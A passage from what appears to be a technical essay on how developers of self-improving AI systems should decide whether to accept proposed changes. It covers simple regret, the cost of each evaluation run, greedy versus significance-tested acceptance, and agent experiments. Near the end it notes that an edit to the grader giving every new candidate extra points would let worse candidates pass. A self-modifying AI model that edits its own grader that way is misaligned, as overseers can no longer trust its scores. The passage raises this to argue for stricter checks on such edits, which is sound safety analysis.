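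Wu and colleagues' statistical Gödel machine accepts only improvements, which avoids bio-creep but also means it rejects useful simplifications that leave the score unchanged.

Rules that protect against decline also slow improvement. In a simulation where each proposal was 4 points better than the latest approved model, average sensitivity over the whole period was 79.0% when every proposal was approved, 77.1% when proposals were compared with the latest approved model, and 75.3% when they were compared with all earlier models. The last rule limited the expected number of bad approvals only within a moving window of 15 time points. Feng and colleagues found that a guarantee without a time limit would greatly reduce performance.

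*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier error guarantees also depend on the patients staying the same, since they hold only if the data come from one unchanging distribution over the entire period. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of the models change over time, their rule approved updates that looked better when tested but later turned out to be worse. They suggest approving quick updates automatically and having human experts do a comprehensive review every couple of years.

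## Accepting changes without confirming each one

The bounds give the minimum number of samples needed, on average, to be nearly certain that a particular change is an improvement. A developer may care only about how good the system is after a hundred changes. Accepting an occasional bad change can then be better than running the test that would have caught it. AlphaZero, for example, reached a very high level of play while adopting every update without testing it.

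### The loss from keeping the higher scorer

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, judge a procedure by its *simple regret*, the mean of the best arm minus the mean of the arm it recommends. Choosing a system a tenth of a point worse than the best gives a simple regret of a tenth of a point. An ordinary error probability counts that choice as an error, the same as choosing a system 20 points worse.

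Suppose a developer runs two systems equally often and keeps the higher scorer. Let s be the standard error of the difference between the scores, and let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the true gap is Δ, the worse system scores higher with probability Φ(−Δ/s), so the average loss is

$$\Delta\,\Phi(-\Delta/s).$$

A larger gap makes mistakes rarer but increases the loss from each one. The average loss is highest when the gap is about 0.75 standard errors. At that gap, the chance of a mistake is 23% and the average loss is 0.17 standard errors.

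With 500 independent runs of each system and success rates near 50%, s is 3.2 points. The average loss is therefore at most about 0.5 points.

| True gap | Chance of keeping the worse system | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 44% | 0.22 points |
| 1 point | 38% | 0.38 points |
| 2.4 points | 22% | 0.54 points |
| 5 points | 6% | 0.28 points |
| 10 points | 0.08% | 0.01 points |

About 1,200 runs in total are enough to keep the average loss below half a point, whatever the gap. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the loss the developer will tolerate, rather than the square of the gap, so a limit of 0.05 points takes about 116,000 runs.

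No procedure is much better. Bubeck and colleagues show that with K arms and n runs, every procedure has an average simple regret of at least (1/20)√(K/n) on some set of arms, which is 0.22 points for two systems and 1,000 runs. Their guarantee for equal sampling is far looser, at 7.4 points, because it holds for every distribution of scores between 0 and 1.

By this measure, a significance test can do much worse than keeping the higher scorer. If a candidate is 4.7 points better, the earlier rule, which requires it to solve at least 27 more of 500 tasks, rejects it more than half the time. The average loss is then 2.7 points, five times the largest average loss from keeping the higher scorer. In return, the test loses almost nothing when the candidate is worse.

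Manski and Tetenov (2016), in *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice*, make a similar objection to how medical trials are sized. Researchers usually choose a size that gives a hypothesis test a certain power, which has little to do with how well doctors will choose treatments afterwards. Manski and Tetenov instead propose choosing a size that allows near-optimal treatment choices.

### Paying for each run

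A developer still has to decide how much loss to tolerate. Harding and Kandasamy (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification*, replace the error level and the budget with one quantity to minimize:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss from the version chosen}]+c\;\mathbb{E}[\text{number of runs}].$$

Here c is the cost of one run, in the same units as the score. If an extra percentage point of success is worth $10,000 to the developer and a run costs $2, then c = 2 × 10⁻⁶.

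For two systems with gap Δ, no procedure can guarantee a total below

$$\frac{\sigma^2c}{4\Delta^2}\log\frac{e\Delta^3}{\sigma^2c}\quad\text{if }\Delta\ge(\sigma^2c)^{1/3},\qquad\text{or}\quad\frac{\Delta}{4}\quad\text{if }\Delta\text{ is smaller}.$$

The change comes at (σ²c)^(1/3) because, for smaller gaps, even the first runs cost more than they save. Reducing the error probability to δ takes on the order of (σ²/Δ²) log(1/δ) runs, and a mistake loses Δ. More runs are worthwhile until they cost more than the losses they prevent, which happens when δ is about σ²c/Δ³. This expression exceeds one when Δ is below (σ²c)^(1/3). The developer should then stop without an answer, or not start, and toss a coin.

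In the example, the change comes at a gap of 0.8 points. If the developer knows that two versions differ by half a point but not which is better, choosing by coin toss loses a quarter of a point on average, or $2,500. The bound implies that no procedure can guarantee a total below $1,250. Confirming the half-point gap at δ = 0.05 would take at least 170,000 runs and cost $340,000.

Usually the developer doesn't know the gap. The algorithm that Harding and Kandasamy propose runs every remaining system once per round and drops any that falls far enough behind the leader. It also has a limit on the runs per system, which rises as systems drop out. If two or more are left at the limit, the algorithm picks the higher scorer, even though the test has not separated them. For two systems, the limit is

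$$\frac{3}{2e}\left(\frac{\sigma}{c}\right)^{2/3},$$

which is about 2,200 runs of each system in the example. One system would need a lead of about 10 points to win before then, so most comparisons would end at the limit. The algorithm comes within logarithmic factors of the lower bound for gaps above the 0.8-point change, but below it the algorithm spends runs that a coin toss would save.

The 0.17 calculation gives a simpler rule for a test of fixed size. With N runs divided equally, the worst-case total is 0.34σ/√N + cN, which is lowest at

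$$N=\left(\frac{0.17\,\sigma}{c}\right)^{2/3}.$$

The rule gives about 1,200 runs when a point is worth $10,000, close to the 1,000 runs needed to test both versions once on SWE-bench Verified. It gives about 26,000 runs when a point is worth $1 million, and reaches the textbook recipe's 62,000 only when a point is worth about $3.6 million.

### Climbing despite harmful changes

The developer of a self-improving system makes this decision repeatedly. Suppose 20% of proposed changes improve the system by 2 points, 40% have no effect and 40% make it 1 point worse, so the average effect is zero. The developer compares each modified system with the current one, using 500 fresh, independent runs of each, and keeps whichever scores higher.

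The rule accepts 74% of the good proposals, 50% of the useless ones and 38% of the harmful ones. Only about 30% of the accepted changes are improvements, and another 30% are harmful. The score still rises by 0.14 points per proposal on average, or 14 points over 100 proposals, because the improvements are larger than the losses and the rule accepts them more often.

The table compares this with stricter rules, and with a second mix in which 5% of proposals are good, 55% change nothing and 40% lose a point. It assumes that effects add up and that the noise and the mix stay the same.

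| Rule | Runs for 100 proposals | 20% good | 5% good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the higher scorer, 500 runs each | 100,000 | +14.4 points | −7.7 points |
| 5% test, 500 runs each | 100,000 | +5.2 points | +0.6 points |
| 5% test, 7,730 runs each | 1.5 million | +31.9 points | +7.9 points |

Keeping the higher scorer gains the most per run when good proposals are common, but makes the system steadily worse when they are rare. It breaks even when about 10% of proposals are good. The large test gains the most per proposal in both cases, so it makes sense if proposals take a lot of work to produce and runs take little.

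For small effects, the average progress per proposal under the higher-scorer rule is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta]+\frac{0.4}{s}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2],$$

where Δ is now positive for improvements and negative for harmful changes. The first term is what the developer would get by accepting proposals on a coin toss. The second is the benefit of testing. It is always positive, but it can be too small to make up for proposals that are harmful on average.

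Antipov and Doerr (2024) prove in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* that a search can even benefit from ignoring noise. They study a program that tries to turn a string of n zeros and ones into all ones. The score is the number of ones before the first zero. In each step, the program flips one random bit and keeps the new string if it scores at least as well. With probability q, the scorer misreads one random bit.

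Most earlier analyses assumed that the program scores its current string again before each comparison, so that a mistakenly high score doesn't last. But if the string begins with 80 ones and the scorer misreads the 11th, the string scores only 10, and a new string with 29 leading ones can replace it. With repeated scoring, the program finishes in a reasonable time only if the noise rate is at most of order (log n)/n². For 100 bits, this is about one misreading in 2,000, ignoring constants.

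If the program keeps the first score instead, it needs on average at most about

$$\frac{(1+q)\,n^2}{(1-q)^2}$$

steps. Even if the scorer misreads a bit half the time, this is only 6n². A string can still get an undeserved high score, for example when a misreading hides its first zero. The program then rejects nearly everything until it happens to flip that bit. The string now deserves its score, and the search continues. A mistake of this kind has a chance of at most q/n per step, and the repair has a chance of at least (1 − q)/n, so the program loses little time.

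The proof covers one artificial problem where a single flip repairs an inflated score. Coding agents' measured scores are nearly always off by a few points. If the current agent's recorded score is 4 points too high, a candidate that is truly 2 points better will beat it only 19% of the time with 500 runs. Never retesting the current agent halves the number of runs, but it can block small improvements until a large one arrives.

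### What experiments found

In experiments with language model agents, false acceptances did not always lower the final score. When ZayxShawn gave an agent one large improvement to find, the greedy rule matched PACE's final gain with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the greedy rule's results varied far more than PACE's because harmful changes caused large drops in some repetitions. On a second set of arithmetic problems, both rules gained 45 points with the larger model, although 11% of the greedy rule's acceptances were false.

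In the Covertype experiment by Sun and colleagues, strict control with REUSE and accepting the highest scorer both ended within 0.04 points of the best result. A rule modeled on how the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents made 34 false acceptances with 2,000 examples, compared with 75 for the highest-scorer rule, but it gained only 3.9 points, compared with 7.0. So the number of false acceptances is a poor guide to how good the final system will be.

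Conditions in both experiments favored loose acceptance. Large improvements were available, and the false acceptances on Covertype did little damage. The calculation that assumes few good proposals predicts a decline, like the one the smallest Qwen model showed under the greedy rule when no large improvement was available.

### When average loss is the wrong measure

Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, object that average regret ignores how the losses are distributed. They describe a treatment whose measured benefit is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, compared with a status quo worth zero. A planner who sees a single result and treats everyone if it is positive has an average regret of 0.16. But the regret is zero 84% of the time and 1, the treatment's full average benefit, the other 16%, when nobody gets the treatment.

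One proposal is to minimize the average squared regret, which counts large losses more heavily. The resulting rule treats a fraction of the population that depends on the strength of the evidence. In the example, the average regret rises to 0.21, but the chance of losing more than 95% of the possible gain falls from 16% to 1.4%. After 100 successes and 99 failures, the rule would treat 54% of people, or 46% if one of the successes had been a failure.

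A developer could similarly send 54% of users' requests to the candidate and the rest to the current system. This limits the damage if the candidate performs a few points worse, but it offers little protection if the candidate can do lasting harm in a single run.

A rare but severe failure can outweigh a gain in the average score. In the search with 20% good proposals, the gain of 14.4 points is worth $144,000 at $10,000 a point. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 also introduces a failure that will eventually cost $10 million but is too rare to show up in the tests. If the higher-scorer rule accepts half of these proposals, the expected cost over 100 proposals is $500,000. The developer needs a separate safeguard against such failures, such as a code review or a limit on what the system may delete.

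Whether the developer can undo a change also matters. A developer who keeps old versions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does in its archive, can return to one if the accepted changes happen to make the system worse. Detecting a drop of 10 points takes a few hundred runs, so occasionally comparing the current version with an old one protects against a large decline with little testing. But restoring old code does not recover deleted data or withdraw messages the agent has already sent.

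A change to the evaluator can invalidate the 0.17 calculation, which assumes that chance is equally likely to favor either system. If an edited grader gives every new candidate 3 extra points, a candidate that is 2 points worse than the current system will usually score higher.

An edit to the method that generates proposals can also do harm that simple regret doesn't measure. Suppose an edit leaves the agent's current score unchanged but lowers the share of good proposals from 20% to 5%. The gap is zero, so the higher-scorer rule accepts the edit half the time, with zero simple regret. But if the edit is accepted, the next 100 proposals will lower the score by 7.7 points instead of raising it by 14.4.

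There is therefore a good case for accepting ordinary edits without confirming each one, if the developer can reverse them and a fair share of proposals are improvements. This case does not extend to edits of the grader, the proposal method or the agent's permissions, which need stricter tests, and often tests of something other than the current score.

### Whether evaluation limits the speed of self-improvement

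Evaluation hardly slows a system's improvement when its gains are large, but confirming small gains quickly uses up even a large budget. At $2 a run, the lower bound on the cost of confirming a 5-point gain is $3,400. A budget of $1 million per confirmation pays for 500,000 runs, which by the same bound is enough to confirm a gain of 0.29 points. Ten times that budget lowers the smallest confirmable gain only to 0.09 points, and halving the price of a run lowers it by less than a third.

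This limit also applies when the developer accepts changes without confirming them. If every effect in the example with 20% good proposals were half as large, the higher-scorer rule would gain 3.7 points from 100 proposals instead of 14.4. The benefit of testing depends on the square of the effects, so halving them cuts progress per run to about a quarter. The advantage over confirmation is that the developer can make some progress with a small budget.

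A developer who expects evaluation to become the bottleneck is assuming that gains will shrink as the easy improvements run out. The opposite assumption is that better systems will propose larger improvements, or that a higher share of the changes they propose will be good. The lower bounds take the performance gap as given, so they can't be used to determine which assumption is right.

Parallel runs reduce the waiting time. If each run takes half an hour, 42,400 runs would take 2.4 years on one machine but about 21 hours on a thousand. The developer can also let the candidate start writing the next version before its own test is finished, and discard that work if the candidate fails. But even parallel runs can't finish before the longest task does. If each change has to wait for results from 32-hour tasks, the system can complete at most about 270 generations a year.

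Running tests in parallel doesn't reduce the total computing they require, and the developer could use the same processors to train better models. This tradeoff matters more when testing takes up a larger share of each generation's computing. For AlphaGo Zero and the ImageNet-100 classifier, testing added little to the computing used for training. A coding agent may need only one session to write an edit but a thousand runs to test it, in which case nearly all the computing goes into evaluation.

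Parallel testing is hardest for training procedures. A developer could do the 17 training runs in the earlier example at once, in the time of one run, but would need 17 times as many processors.
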